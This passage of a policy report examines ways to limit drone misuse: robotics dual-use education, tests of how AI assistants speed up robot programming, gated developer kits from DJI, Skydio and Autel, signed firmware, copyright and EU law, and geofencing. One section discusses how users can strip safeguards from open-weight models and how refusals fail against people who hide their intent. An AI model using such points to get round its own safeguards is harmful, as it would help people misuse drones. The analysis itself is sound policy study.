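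Instead they propose a four-part roadmap that includes education. Most technical universities don't teach engineers about dual-use risk, and where ethics classes exist, students may see them as unrelated to engineering. Righetti and Boulanin would add the subject to core robotics courses, for instance when students design a system for a particular job. Teachers would need training first.

They would also encourage people to assess risks. Funding agencies could make an assessment a condition of a grant, professional societies could supply checklists, and journals could require an assessment in papers on high-risk applications. Awards for good assessments would be cheaper and need less agreement.

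The most contentious part is moderation, which would limit the spread of high-risk material. The biology preprint servers bioRxiv and medRxiv already screen submissions for biosecurity and health risks, and Righetti and Boulanin suggest something similar for robotics papers. For some code repositories, users might have to prove their identity and state what they want the code for, as customers of gene synthesis companies commonly do. The robotics community would sort work into risk levels, so that low-risk work faced no such requirements. Righetti and Boulanin also want a professional body to document real cases of misuse, including which technology people used and for what. Such a register would be valuable because existing counts of drone attacks rarely include the software used.

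Finally, roboticists would agree on which uses the field treats as off-limits. Boston Dynamics, Unitree and four other robotics organisations have called for regulation against arming general-purpose robots, but Righetti and Boulanin find such efforts too narrow and expect slow progress. States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 and remain widely divided, though they agreed on some general principles in 2019.

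In IEEE Spectrum, Righetti and Boulanin add a practical reason for engineers to act: if they do nothing, they may face a public backlash or badly designed rules that harm open science. The roadmap is sensible, but much of it relies on universities, funders and journals, which have little influence over volunteers who write flight firmware. That firmware is closer to actual misuse than most academic papers are.

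### Whether AI assistants lower the skill needed

The likelihood of misuse can also change after a release. If an AI assistant can explain a package and write code for it, less skilled people can use software that has been public for years.

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, ran an experiment on this called *Project Fetch* (2025). In August 2025 it randomly divided eight of its researchers and engineers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four. Each team had a day to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball, and only one team could use Claude. Both teams began with the manufacturer's handheld controller. They then had to connect a laptop to the robot's camera and lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance), write a program to steer the robot, and finally make it find and retrieve the ball by itself.

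The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the team without Claude completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the Claude team took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot. The other team gave up on the easiest method because of incorrect information online, and still had no connection by lunch. But that team wrote its steering program and worked out the robot's position faster, and the Claude team wrote about nine times as much code, some of which was a distraction. Neither team got the robot to retrieve the ball by itself.

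With only two teams and one day, luck could explain a good part of the difference. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so losing it may have disoriented them, and Anthropic expects a smaller gap among people less familiar with AI. But the organisers eventually gave the team without Claude a hint about the connection, which probably narrowed the gap. Anthropic also sells Claude, so it has an interest in showing that Claude helps, although it was open about where it didn't.

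*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports a follow-up in which a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, was given the same robot and almost no help. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the initial prompt and approved the model's commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, the model took 9 minutes and 35 seconds on average over three trials, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without it. Ten months earlier, Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the work alone and got stuck connecting to the robot.

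Opus 4.7 still failed to fetch the ball. It could move the robot behind the ball and knock the ball towards home, but it controlled the ball poorly. A researcher with more robotics experience programmed the whole task. Ilie and colleagues also note that none of the tasks involved low-level control, such as working out how to drive the robot's motors. This is less of a limitation for drones than it might seem, because a person adding a function to a drone usually starts with an autopilot that can already make it hover, just as the robot could already walk.

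In *Robot builds a robot's brain*, Burke (2025) had AI models write all of the code for a drone's ground station, about 10,000 lines. In test flights the drone took off, flew to a point on the map and returned. The project took about 100 hours of human time, while Burke estimates that a similar system he and his students had built over the previous four years took about 2,000. That estimate is rough, partly because he derived it from course credits. Burke is an electrical engineering professor who had worked on such software for years and knew what to ask for, so a beginner might have fared much worse.

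AI assistance adds more risk where no finished package exists and a person would otherwise have to hire a programmer. It adds less for autopilots and ground stations, because anyone can already download ArduPilot or QGroundControl. Burke thought in the summer of 2025 that AI could not yet write a full autopilot like ArduPilot, which has about a million lines of code, but models have improved a great deal since.

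That kind of custom work is getting easier. *AeroGen* (2026) describes a system that writes programs for civilian drone missions. It generated complete programs of 70 to 407 lines from four to seven lines of plain English, each in under 200 seconds. However, the system's designers had already given it descriptions of the drone's commands and flight limits, and the line counts don't show whether a beginner could have spotted a mistake in the programs.

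Fewer studies test real beginners. *SkillComposer* (2026) reports a test with 12 people who had little or no experience of robotics or programming, but they used an AI model in both conditions, so the test cannot show how they would have managed without one. There is good reason to think that AI saves technically able people a lot of time in programming robots, but there is much less evidence about what someone who starts with no skills could do with it.

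### What refusals can achieve

Companies that run AI models on their own servers have some control over who gets help, because they can train the models to refuse dangerous requests and can watch for abuse. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the parameters and anyone can download them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, users can remove the safeguards from such a model much more easily than from a hosted one, and the developer cannot recall it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers can no longer see how people use it.

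Open-weight models are now only months behind closed ones, so refusals by hosted assistants would not keep the best help out of reach for long. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

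Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months on its own general index since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. None of these figures measures drone programming, where the gap could be different. But no public closed model had reached Kimi's general score before September 2026, months after Opus 4.7 easily completed most of the robot tasks. If general ability carries over to robotics, an open-weight model can probably do those tasks already.

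Tse and colleagues note that running and modifying the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so they expect well-resourced groups to pose most of the risk from the most capable models. A lone attacker would probably find a hosted assistant much more convenient than running one of these models.

Even there, refusals have a basic weakness with drones, because a surveyor and an attacker could both ask for the same program that flies to a list of points. An assistant that refused every such request would be useless to the surveyor. Refusals therefore work mainly against people who reveal what they intend. Some would, just as many of van ’t Land's plotters did online. A company that hosts an assistant may notice such a person, but not if he runs the model on his own computer.

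## Gated access to developer tools

A drone manufacturer can vet the people who use its developer tools, just as an AI company can vet the users of an assistant it hosts. DJI's programme is the most important example because the company dominates the civilian market.

### Registering an app with DJI

Suppose the agronomist hires a developer to build her thistle finder as a phone app for a DJI drone. To open an account, he supplies an email address and either a phone number or a credit card, which DJI uses for verification and does not charge, according to DJI's *Run Sample Application* (2020). Under DJI's *End User License Agreement*, he must be at least 18 and, if he is acting for a company, be authorized to sign for it. DJI may collect more information to verify his identity and share it with business partners for that purpose, but the sign-up instructions don't mention an identity document.

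Next he requests an application key, a string of characters that identifies his app to DJI. He enters the app's name, platform, category and description, and DJI emails him to complete the process. The instructions don't mention anyone at DJI reading the description before sending the email.

He then copies the key into the app. When the agronomist first opens it, the app connects to a DJI server, which checks the key. DJI also receives an identifier for her phone, derived from scrambled versions of its device and SIM numbers. According to DJI's *SDK Manager* (2016), the phone stores the result so she can fly offline later, but when online, the app confirms that DJI still authorises it. The current version of the kit also verifies the key with DJI's server. DJI's support staff say the company abandoned an earlier activation step that tied the app to a particular aircraft.

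DJI sets no limit on how many keys a developer can request for mobile apps, or on how many phones can activate each app.

### Extra approval for custom payloads

If the thistle finder runs on a small computer attached to the drone, the developer needs the Payload SDK, which has more requirements. DJI's *PSDK API Overview* tells developers of payload devices to register an enterprise account. In *How to Become a Payload SDK Developer*, DJI also asks for a registered legal entity and a written proposal, and says that universities and government bodies may apply. That guidance describes an evaluation before development begins, but DJI has since dropped the evaluation, and developers can now start work as soon as they have created their application online.

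DJI lets a developer distribute an unverified payload application to at most 20 devices before it reviews the application. To exceed that limit, the developer applies for "production mode" and submits documents such as a company description and test reports on the payload. DJI lifts the limit if it approves them. Kono describes this process in *DJI Drone Development Tips*, based on experience at Mamezou, a Japanese company developing a robot that cleans solar panels and a drone to carry it.

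DJI also requires payloads for the Matrice 4E and 4T, released in January 2025, and for later models to contain an authentication chip. Kono had to connect the drone to a computer with internet access and link the payload to that aircraft before the payload could use DJI's tools. The aircraft then recorded the chip, and DJI's developer site added the payload to its count. This makes the 20-device limit easier to enforce than if it were only a written rule. But DJI markets the chip as a way to ensure compatibility and protect data, and older models such as the Matrice 350 don't need it.

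### What DJI dropped in 2021

DJI used to limit mobile apps too. Under DJI's (2018) membership terms, a free account covered 20 activations, each for one app on one aircraft, and a professional membership cost $99 a year. In a notice dated 3 November, DJI (2021) abolished these membership levels and gave all registered developers unlimited activations.

DJI also stopped requiring approval of payload applications before development and made production mode free. *What is development mode?*, by the drone reseller heliguy, describes the older procedure, in which a company emailed DJI a scan of its business licence and information about the project, then paid a fee. DJI kept the production review and its paperwork (DJI, 2021). DJI's documents give the old limit for unreviewed payloads as nine or ten, about half the present limit of 20.

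DJI said the changes were meant to attract developers. More than 80,000 had already used its kits, and over 30 outside payloads had reached mass production. DJI also cut hardware prices, lowering one connector from $990 to $450. The old limit on activations looks more like a way to sell memberships than a safety measure, since developers could pay for more. Dropping the limit probably made little difference to the risk of an attack by one person, who would rarely need more than 20 activations.

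### What each check can detect

Gated access combines four functions that catch different problems: identifying developers, limiting the commands available to them, reviewing their applications and revoking their access.

An identity check can reveal that a company does not exist, or that someone DJI has removed and barred from its developer site has come back under the same details. It provides almost no evidence of intent, and a phone number is weak proof of identity. The check is probably most useful after an attack, when investigators who recover an app can ask DJI who registered its key. It may also deter some people who don't want to leave a name.

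Limits on commands apply even to users nobody suspects, but they provide no information about the user. In its developer policy, DJI reserves the right to restrict speed, altitude, autopilot use, and payload type and weight. Developers need DJI's written permission to release an app that removes such restrictions.

On the DJI Matrice 350, these limits differ by port. According to *Lowering Barriers to Entry for Fully-Integrated Custom Payloads on a DJI Matrice*, one port lets a payload control the flight and read the drone's cameras but not send video to the pilot's controller. The other lets it send video but not control the flight or read the cameras. The researchers wanted the drone to find safe landing places in lava fields while its pilot watched, so they had to connect their payload to both ports.

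Stricter limits would cause more trouble for honest users. The most useful commands in a developer kit, such as "fly to this point" and "send me the camera image", are also among the most useful for scouting a target. If a manufacturer removed them, nobody could use the kit for the thistle finder.

Of the four checks, review is the only one in which a person is likely to consider what a project is for. A reviewer might notice that a company has no history, that a payload's drawings don't match its description, or that the payload failed its tests. But DJI promises never to ask for a developer's code, so its reviewers have to judge a program from documents.

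DJI requires a review only when a developer wants more than 20 devices. That makes sense if the aim is to catch defective products before many customers buy them, but it is a poor way to find a lone attacker, who may want just one device. The review could be more effective against a supplier trying to equip an armed group with hundreds of identical payloads.

A manufacturer can revoke a developer's access only if somebody notices the misuse. DJI's licence allows it to collect flight data from apps, including position, altitude and payload use, so the company could notice some suspicious flights. But a flight over a power station looks much the same whether the pilot is inspecting it or scouting it. Owners can also keep the flight app offline.

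DJI can end a developer's licence at any time by written notice. However, an app receives notice that it has lost authorisation only when it connects to DJI's server, and DJI's support staff describe registration as "a one-time process" in *MSDK Internet Connection*. Withdrawing a key also affects every user of an app, because all copies share the same key. If one customer used a popular mapping app to scout a prison, withdrawing its key would also cut off the farmers who use it. DJI's policies don't state how often the company has refused or removed developers over misuse.

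### Skydio and Autel

Skydio, an American manufacturer, released a developer kit and later closed access to it. SlashGear's *Skydio Autonomy Platform Brings R1 Self-Driving Drone Smarts To Devs* described the kit's 2018 launch for the R1, the company's first drone. The tools covered subject tracking, path planning and collision avoidance, and developers could test programs on a simulated drone.

By November 2019 Skydio was keeping its developer kit private. Its chief executive, Adam Bry, told Murison (2019), in *Ethics in the Drone Industry & AI's Slippery Slope*, that a short-term concern was making sure people did not abuse it, and that he worried about "a programmable flying robot in the hands of a bad actor". Keeping the kit private gave Skydio more control over its use, but Bry also said that more people wanted it than the company could support, so it is hard to tell how much of the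 restriction was about safety.

In *Skydio SDK access*, posted on an owners' forum, singular.droid said they ran a small machine-vision software consultancy and wanted to build something for sports. Skydio's support staff gave them an address for access requests, but they got no answer. Another member later posted a reply from Skydio, dated November 2022, saying the company had no active SDK programme and no timeline for restarting one. Two posts by strangers are thin evidence, but they suggest that Skydio was turning harmless projects away without assessing them.

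Skydio's developer page now links directly to interfaces for planning missions, starting flights from other software and real-time control of the X10D, a model for defence and government customers. Developers have to request the specification needed to build custom attachments. When Skydio announced that specification in March 2025, its examples included devices for delivering and dropping payloads. The company has changed its position on weapons since Bry's interview, but it still restricts access to the attachment specification more tightly than access to flight commands. That seems right, because an attachment can change what a drone is physically able to do.

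Skydio's *API & ICD Terms of Service* allow the company to monitor how developers use its APIs (the commands that outside programs can send), audit their applications and suspend anyone who presents "a credible risk of harm". Developers need Skydio's written approval before they sell an application or make it available to others. When commands pass through its cloud, Skydio should be able to cut off a developer faster than DJI can withdraw a stored authorisation, but Skydio also supports installations on local networks.

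DJI's production review depends on the number of devices, while Skydio's approval for commercial distribution depends on who gets the application. Neither depends directly on how dangerous the software is, so a skilled person working alone could write a dangerous program without needing either approval.

Autel Robotics, a Chinese competitor of DJI, asks about a payload's purpose before development starts, whereas DJI may not ask for documents until a developer wants more than 20 devices. According to Autel's *How to Use PSDK*, a company must register by email before it can develop a payload. It must give its real name, location and industry, and describe the payload's design, features and purpose. Autel still relies on the applicant's own account of what the payload is for.

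### What happens outside the gate

Even an accurate application doesn't rule out misuse. A developer who writes a thistle finder for an agronomist could describe it truthfully, but if he sells it, a buyer might adapt it to search for something else. General tools make this problem worse, because a flight planner that a manufacturer approves for surveying can plan a flight over almost anything.

Many people who misuse drones don't need developer tools. Gated access to an SDK doesn't stop someone who flies a shop-bought drone with the software supplied, as Islamic State fighters probably did.

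Open-source autopilots have no gate either. Anyone DJI or Skydio refuses can download ArduPilot or PX4, so a refusal mainly makes the project more work. The researchers who built the lava-field payload think it adds a lot. Someone building a drone has to understand control systems, electronics, telemetry, assembly and safe testing before starting on the payload, and for a team without experts the lost time soon outweighs the savings. The researchers were advising scientists, but someone plotting an attack would face the same obstacles.

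Gated access therefore has some value against people with little skill or patience. It does less to stop people who already build drones, as some of the plotters van 't Land describes did. It will probably weaken further as AI assistants do more of the programming.

### Costs for legitimate developers

Several small requirements together make access harder for students. People under 18 cannot accept DJI's licence. Autel registers organisations, so a student needs the backing of a university or company. DJI sells its authentication chips in packs of 50 for HK$560, about US$70, which a laboratory can easily afford, but a pack is wasteful for someone building a single payload.

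Lost time is often a bigger problem than expense. The lava-field researchers found that DJI's documentation lacked some essential information, and they waited one or two business days for each answer on its developer forum. A firmware update at a DJI store disabled one of their connectors on the first attempt. They say some scientists prefer to add duplicate sensors and power supplies to avoid using the drone's own computer. These problems come more from closed software and poor documentation than from identity checks, but a manufacturer that restricts access usually controls the documentation too.

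In its licence, DJI disclaims any duty to keep information from developers confidential and warns that it may be developing competing products. A start-up that wants to pass the production review may therefore have to describe its best idea to a future competitor. DJI's promise not to request code helps, but a product description can still reveal a lot. The licence also lets DJI stop providing the kit, or any feature of it, without notice.

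Country restrictions can exclude people regardless of what they want to do. DJI and Skydio both require developers to obey export law, and DJI's licence mentions exports to and from the United States. A crop researcher in a country under sanctions may have no lawful way to get the tools, while a government weapons programme there could probably set up a foreign company to apply on its behalf, or pay engineers to work from open-source code. The restrictions might therefore do more to stop the researcher than the weapons programme.

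### Gating open repositories

Righetti and Boulanin would extend checks on identity and end use to high-risk open-source code. A trusted source would verify who each user was, and professional bodies such as the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society could define the risk levels. Medium-risk work would face some screening, and high-risk work might need further safeguards. Work the field judged unacceptable would lose access to mainstream venues. Shared, open tools could run the checks so that each project would not have to invent its own.

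Righetti and Boulanin also suggest that users formally accept terms. Maintainers could then blacklist anyone who broke the terms, withdraw their access or refuse them updates. They concede that such self-regulation might not be enough to hold violators legally accountable, but they see an advantage in rules that the field could apply in every country.

Gated access to developer tools has a precedent in gene synthesis, where companies that make DNA to order ask customers who they are and what they want it for. The same questions make sense for code, but the comparison is weaker after access is granted. A customer who wants a different piece of DNA has to place another order, and the company can check the requested sequence as well as the customer. Someone who downloads a code repository gets all of it at once and can copy it for free.

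ArduPilot's open licence lets anyone who has the code pass it on, so if its maintainers restricted access to approved users, any of those users could lawfully publish the code elsewhere.

A gate is more likely to succeed with unpublished work, such as a finished package for coordinating swarms, provided its developers choose a licence that restricts sharing. It would also work better if users needed frequent updates, since that would give them a reason to stay in good standing. But most maintainers would know even less about their users than DJI does. They have no authentication chips or activation records, and volunteers would have to judge whether a stranger's stated purpose was plausible.

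The commercial programmes give some reason to share Righetti and Boulanin's fear that gated access could become a pretext for closing research. DJI reserves the right to disable functions "for any or for no reason", and in 2019 Skydio's safety concerns and its shortage of support staff both favoured restricting access. A company on a committee that set risk levels could argue that a rival's free software was too dangerous to share. A government could press maintainers to refuse access to foreigners, or demand a list of everyone who had downloaded a package.

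Righetti and Boulanin want clear rules. These would need to include published criteria, reasons for every refusal and a way to appeal, because applicants could not otherwise tell a safety decision from a commercial or political one. Choosing the "trusted source" would still be difficult. Limiting it to universities or employers would exclude independent hobbyists, even though ArduPilot began as a hobby project.

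## Signed firmware

Vetting developers does little good if anyone can replace a drone's own software with a version that ignores the manufacturer's limits. Manufacturers guard against this by signing their firmware. The technique comes from general computer security, where it is mainly used to keep intruders out of a customer's machine, and it is better at that than at restraining the customer.

### How the check works

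When a manufacturer finishes a new version of its firmware, it runs the file through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length, often 256 bits. Changing a single character of the firmware produces a completely different hash. A 256-bit hash has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so nobody has a practical way to write a second file with the same hash. The manufacturer then uses a secret key to compute a signature from the hash and sends out the signature with the firmware.

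The drone stores a matching public key. When it receives a file, it computes the file's hash and uses the public key to check the signature against that hash. If the check fails, the drone doesn't run the code. Someone who takes the drone apart and reads the public key still can't sign code, because that key can only check signatures.

RSA is one widely used way to do this. The manufacturer multiplies two prime numbers to get n and publishes n along with an exponent, e. Its secret key is another exponent, d, which it chooses so that e undoes the effect of d. The signature is s = Hᵈ mod n, where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. The drone checks that sᵉ mod n = H.

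With the toy values n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, a file with a hash of 9 gets the signature 9⁷ mod 33 = 15. The drone computes 15³ = 3,375, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 33, so the file passes. If someone alters the file and its hash becomes 10, the old signature still gives 9 and the check fails. To sign the altered file, an attacker would need d, and in practice finding d means factoring n into its two primes. Anyone can factor 33, but not the numbers of 600 digits or more that real systems use.

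### Start-up, updates and old versions

Secure boot repeats the signature check every time the drone starts. The first code to run, called the root of trust, sits in a part of the chip that nobody can rewrite after manufacture. Starting with this code, each program checks the next before running it, up to the flight software.

DJI has published a security white paper since 2020, and a later edition added newer models such as the Mavic 3. The root of trust in DJI's drones is the Core Crypto Engine, a component built into a larger chip to handle keys, identity and secure boot for the whole system (DJI, 2022). According to DroneDJ, a protected area of the processor manages the firmware checks, and DJI disables the debug ports, which engineers use to inspect a chip, before it ships the drone. heliguy's *Addressing data security concerns with DJI drones* lists the models that have secure boot,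 based on the 2025 white paper. They include the Inspire 3, which film crews use, and small consumer drones such as the Mini 2 SE.

Secure update applies the same check earlier, before the drone installs a new version. A drone needs both checks because the update check rejects a bad file before it overwrites a good one, while the start-up check catches changes made to the drone's storage outside the update process.

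Old firmware versions remain a problem because their signatures don't expire. If DJI fixes a serious flaw in version 5, version 4 still carries a valid signature, and an attacker who could reinstall it would bring the flaw back. To prevent this, a manufacturer can include the version number in the signed file and have the drone store the lowest version it may accept. That record has to be kept where an attacker cannot reset it, which could be the kind of tamper-resistant storage DJI uses for serial numbers and device certificates.

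### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the manufacturer's secret key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the code is safe. If a thief copied the key and signed a harmful update, or a government forced the company to sign one, every drone would accept it. Signing therefore wouldn't reassure an American official who distrusts DJI itself.

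The signature also contains no information about the flight, so the agronomist's drone would pass the same check whether it was flying to a wheat field or a power station. The check also succeeds if someone adds a payload or uses a phone app or companion computer to pick the drone's destinations, because none of these changes the firmware.

Someone who builds a drone around another flight controller, as some of the plotters van 't Land describes may have done, avoids the manufacturer's firmware check.

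Signing restrains owners indirectly by protecting the limits a manufacturer has written into the firmware. Geofencing and height limits work only while the owner cannot install firmware without them. The same is true of Remote ID, the signal that broadcasts a drone's identity and position, so US rules require manufacturers to make it tamper-resistant.

### Flaws and outside audits

Signed firmware can still contain security flaws. Seven researchers from Bochum and Saarbrücken examined the firmware of several DJI drones and found security flaws, some of them serious, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Security vulnerabilities detected in drones made by DJI*. An attacker who exploits such a flaw may be able to make genuine firmware misbehave without replacing it. Secure updates are part of the remedy because they let the manufacturer send out a repair that owners can trust to be genuine.

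Reports of drones flying with altered firmware in war are a further reason to doubt DroneDJ's claim that secure boot makes it "impossible" to load unauthorised firmware. An army can assign specialists to the job, so these reports don't show that an ordinary owner could do it alone. But other people can use the specialists' work once it circulates.

DJI cites outside audits as evidence of its security, but the audits differ in what they cover. According to DJI's *Security Audits & Certifications*, the Core Crypto Engine received a certificate in 2022 under FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for cryptographic products. The certificate is for Level 1, the lowest of four levels, and covers the component that does the cryptographic calculations, not the flight code. In 2024 the consultancy FTI examined the Mavic 3T with its app and controller. It found that flight data American operators chose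 to share with DJI stayed on servers in the United States, and that the drone sent nothing out in offline mode. These findings are useful for assessing privacy but give little evidence about whether someone could get past the firmware check.

OnDefend's *DJI Drone Security Assessment 2026* (2026) describes the security firm's DJI-authorised examination of two drone platforms. The firm's equipment checks for hidden radio channels, counterfeit parts and undocumented hardware changes. OnDefend recommends continued testing of firmware and updates. It sells such testing, but the advice is sound because an audit applies only to the version tested, and the next signed update could behave differently.

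### Copyright law in the United States

An American owner who gets past a firmware lock may break copyright law, whatever she does with the drone afterwards. Section 1201 of the copyright statute, set out in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 12*, forbids circumventing a technical measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. Firmware is a copyrighted work, and DJI both signs and encrypts its firmware. Encryption plainly controls access. A signature check alone is a harder case, because it controls what the drone will run rather than who can read DJI's code. But the government has granted exemptions for people who want to run other software on phones, smart televisions and routers, which suggests that owners of locked devices would be unwise to rely on that distinction.

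Guidance from the U.S. Copyright Office lists permanent exemptions for reverse engineering, encryption research and security testing, among others, but each applies only in the circumstances that the statute defines. The Librarian of Congress can add temporary exemptions every three years on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office.

Two of the temporary exemptions in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* matter most for drones. The first covers good-faith security research. Under the Office's 2024 rule, researchers must work on a lawfully acquired device or have permission from the system's owner or operator. A university team that buys a drone and looks for flaws in its firmware should therefore have some protection.

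The other exemption covers the diagnosis, maintenance and repair of devices designed primarily for consumers. A hobbyist's camera drone probably qualifies, while an enterprise model such as the Matrice 350 probably doesn't. The exemption also doesn't cover changing what a device does. According to *US Copyright Office Expands Rights to Repair Software-Enabled Devices*, a post on the law-firm blog IP Update, the proposal behind the 2021 rule included "modification", but the final version for consumer devices left it out. The exemption for land vehicles, boats and farm machinery does allow modification, but it doesn't list aircraft. The agronomist could therefore unlock her tractor's software to modify it, but probably not her drone's.

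The temporary exemptions do not allow anyone to sell tools for getting past a lock, so an owner without the technical skill to do the work may get little from a right to repair.

These exemptions will probably last until October 2030. On 28 October 2026, the U.S. Copyright Office announced that the Register would recommend renewing all the existing exemptions except the one for repairing medical devices, which faces a full review because opponents objected to it (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026).

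Copyright law is a poor way to control dangerous drones because it was not meant to separate harmful changes from harmless ones. Section 1201 is more likely to worry a university's lawyers than a person planning a violent crime. The Librarian of Congress acknowledged part of this problem in 2024, writing that the security and reliability of software in devices went beyond section 1201 and might need a broader solution.

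### The EU's rule on radio software

The European Union came close to requiring software locks on many radio devices. The Radio Equipment Directive, *Directive 2014/53/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), covers products that use radio waves to communicate or to determine position. Most small drones do both. Under Article 3(3)(i), certain devices must accept new software only if someone has demonstrated that the device and software together still comply with the directive. This duty takes effect only when the European Commission adopts a further act naming the types of device. Article 4 works in a similar way and would require manufacturers to tell authorities which combinations of device and software comply.

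The rule concerned radio rather than weapons, and the European Commission said in an explanatory paper that new software could make a device transmit with more power or on forbidden frequencies, or interfere with emergency calls. The paper also explained that the directive does not apply again when a user changes a device for personal use. An owner who replaced her drone's firmware would therefore have new duties under the directive only if she made significant changes and then supplied the drone to someone else. Article 3(3)(i) would instead have required the manufacturer to stop her from loading the software. A manufacturer might have done this by locking only the radio, but locking the whole drone would often have been simpler.

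The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), which campaigns for users' control over their software, led the opposition. Its *EU Radio Lockdown Directive* argued that manufacturers would have little reason to certify other people's software, especially for products they no longer wanted to support, so owners would have to discard working devices or keep using them without security fixes. It also argued that small manufacturers could not afford to test every free alternative and that large ones would benefit from keeping rivals' software off their hardware. Small Business Standards' *Towards a Horizontal Market for Radio Equipment and Reconfigurable Radio Systems (RRS)* made a related point about small European software firms, many of which run their products on other companies' hardware.

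FSFE also commissioned a legal study from the lawyer Till Jaeger, who found the article incompatible with version 3 of the GNU General Public License. That version requires anyone selling a consumer product that contains the licensed software to let buyers install modified copies. ArduPilot uses this licence, while PX4 uses one without that condition. A company selling drones with ArduPilot to consumers could therefore have been legally required to lock them against modified software, which would have broken the licence and ended the company's right to distribute ArduPilot.

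In April 2025 the Commission asked for evidence on whether to activate the rule, according to Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU law. The German industry association Bitkom, which represents more than 2,200 companies, also objected, though it was less concerned about owners' freedom. Its *On the Call for Evidence* (2025) said that most manufacturers already took measures to keep updated devices compliant and that few products had broken the rules because of new software. Bitkom wanted better enforcement of existing law and, if the evidence justified new rules, narrow ones for high-risk products.

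The Commission decided in January 2026 to drop the plan, according to FSFE's *Victory after a decade preventing Radio Lockdown* (2026). A study for the Commission, published in December 2025, had compared five options and recommended voluntary guidance. FSFE quotes its conclusion that the risks "remain theoretical and have not materialised in a systemic manner". FSFE campaigned against the plan, so it has a reason to emphasise favourable findings, but Bitkom, on the manufacturers' side, had reached much the same view of the evidence.

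Manufacturers may still lock their drones, but this article does not require them to. The Commission cannot delete the article from the directive on its own, and FSFE warns that the same idea could return in other laws. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/339* (2026) repeals the EU's existing cybersecurity rules for radio equipment from 11 December 2027, when the broader Cyber Resilience Act applies. That act requires manufacturers to protect programs from changes the user has not authorised, which leaves room for user-authorised changes.

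### Who should hold the key

Signing is most valuable against an attack on many owners at once. If firmware is unsigned, someone who breaks into a manufacturer's download server could send harmful firmware to thousands of drones. Signing means the attacker would also need the secret key, which a careful company keeps well away from the server. Signing also protects someone who buys a second-hand drone or leaves one with a repairer, because the seller or repairer can't easily hide altered firmware in it.

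The drawback of signed firmware is that owners depend on the manufacturer. If it stops issuing updates, the owner of a locked drone cannot get them elsewhere, even if the aircraft still flies well. In the United States, even a manufacturer willing to continue may need permission, because updates to foreign-made drones currently rely on a government waiver. A laboratory that wants to change how the aircraft stabilises itself has to buy a different drone. A customer who no longer trusts the manufacturer cannot keep the hardware and replace the software.

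Independent audits are difficult mainly because of encryption, not signing. Signing stops people from running altered firmware, but it doesn't stop them from reading the original. A manufacturer could publish readable firmware and still sign it, so that outsiders could look for flaws without being able to install their own version. It would probably object that competitors could copy the code and attackers could study it. Both risks are real, but the Bochum and Saarbrücken researchers found serious flaws even in a closed product, and attackers who find such flaws can keep them secret.

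Manufacturers could also let owners add their own public keys, but only with physical access to the drone. Owners could then sign and install other firmware, while an attacker on the internet still could not. This would keep most of the protection against hijacking and malicious updates. However, manufacturers would give up control over what firmware owners run, and could no longer keep geofencing and Remote ID in place unless they locked those functions separately.

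The value of signed firmware depends on the kind of misuse. A determined attacker can use an open autopilot instead. A careless hobbyist who wants to fly higher than the rules allow is much less likely to build a new aircraft to do it, so a firmware lock may well be enough to deter him.

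## Geofencing

Of the limits that locked firmware protects, the geofence matters most for security because it keeps a drone away from particular places. DJI began building no-fly zones into its drones in 2013. In January 2025 it replaced the zones in the United States with warnings, and critics said this removed an important safeguard. They may be right, but there is little evidence about how effective the zones had been.

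### How a fence works

A geofence needs an estimate of the drone's position, a map of zones, a test of whether the position lies inside one, and a response. DJI's system gets the position from satellite navigation and compares it with a map of no-fly zones, as Leswing explained in *Why Your Drone Can’t Fly Near Airports Anymore* (2015).

For a circular zone, the software only has to check whether the drone's distance from the centre is less than the radius. An irregular site needs a polygon. In one standard test, the software extends a line from the drone in any direction and counts how often it crosses the boundary. An odd count means the drone is inside, because a line that starts outside enters and leaves the zone equally often, which gives an even count.

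Near airports the zones also depend on height. *Evaluating Small UAS Operations and National Airspace System Interference Using AeroScope* (Wallace, Kiernan and colleagues, 2019) describes an inner circle where DJI's software allowed no flight. Beyond it, the height limit started at 20 metres and rose at 15 degrees, out to a distance of a mile. At 500 metres past the circle, the limit would be 20 + 500 × tan 15°, or about 154 metres. That is higher than the 400 feet (122 metres) US rules generally allow, so a pilot could stay within the software's limit and still break the law. DJI later added "bow tie" zones to protect runway approaches, according to AOPA, an American pilots' association.

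According to Hunterbrook Media's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*, DJI drones would not take off inside a no-fly zone. A drone that reached the border from outside slowed down and hovered. If it got in, it landed by itself, and the pilot could only steer it sideways on the way down.

A permanent zone around an airport can stay in a drone's stored map for years, but a temporary zone, such as one for a wildfire or a football match, has no effect until the drone receives the new map data.

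### How much room a drone needs to stop

If the software reacted only at a prison wall, the drone would come to a stop somewhere over the prison. It has to act earlier, at a distance that allows for an error in the position estimate, the distance the drone covers before it responds, and the distance it needs for braking:

margin = position error + speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

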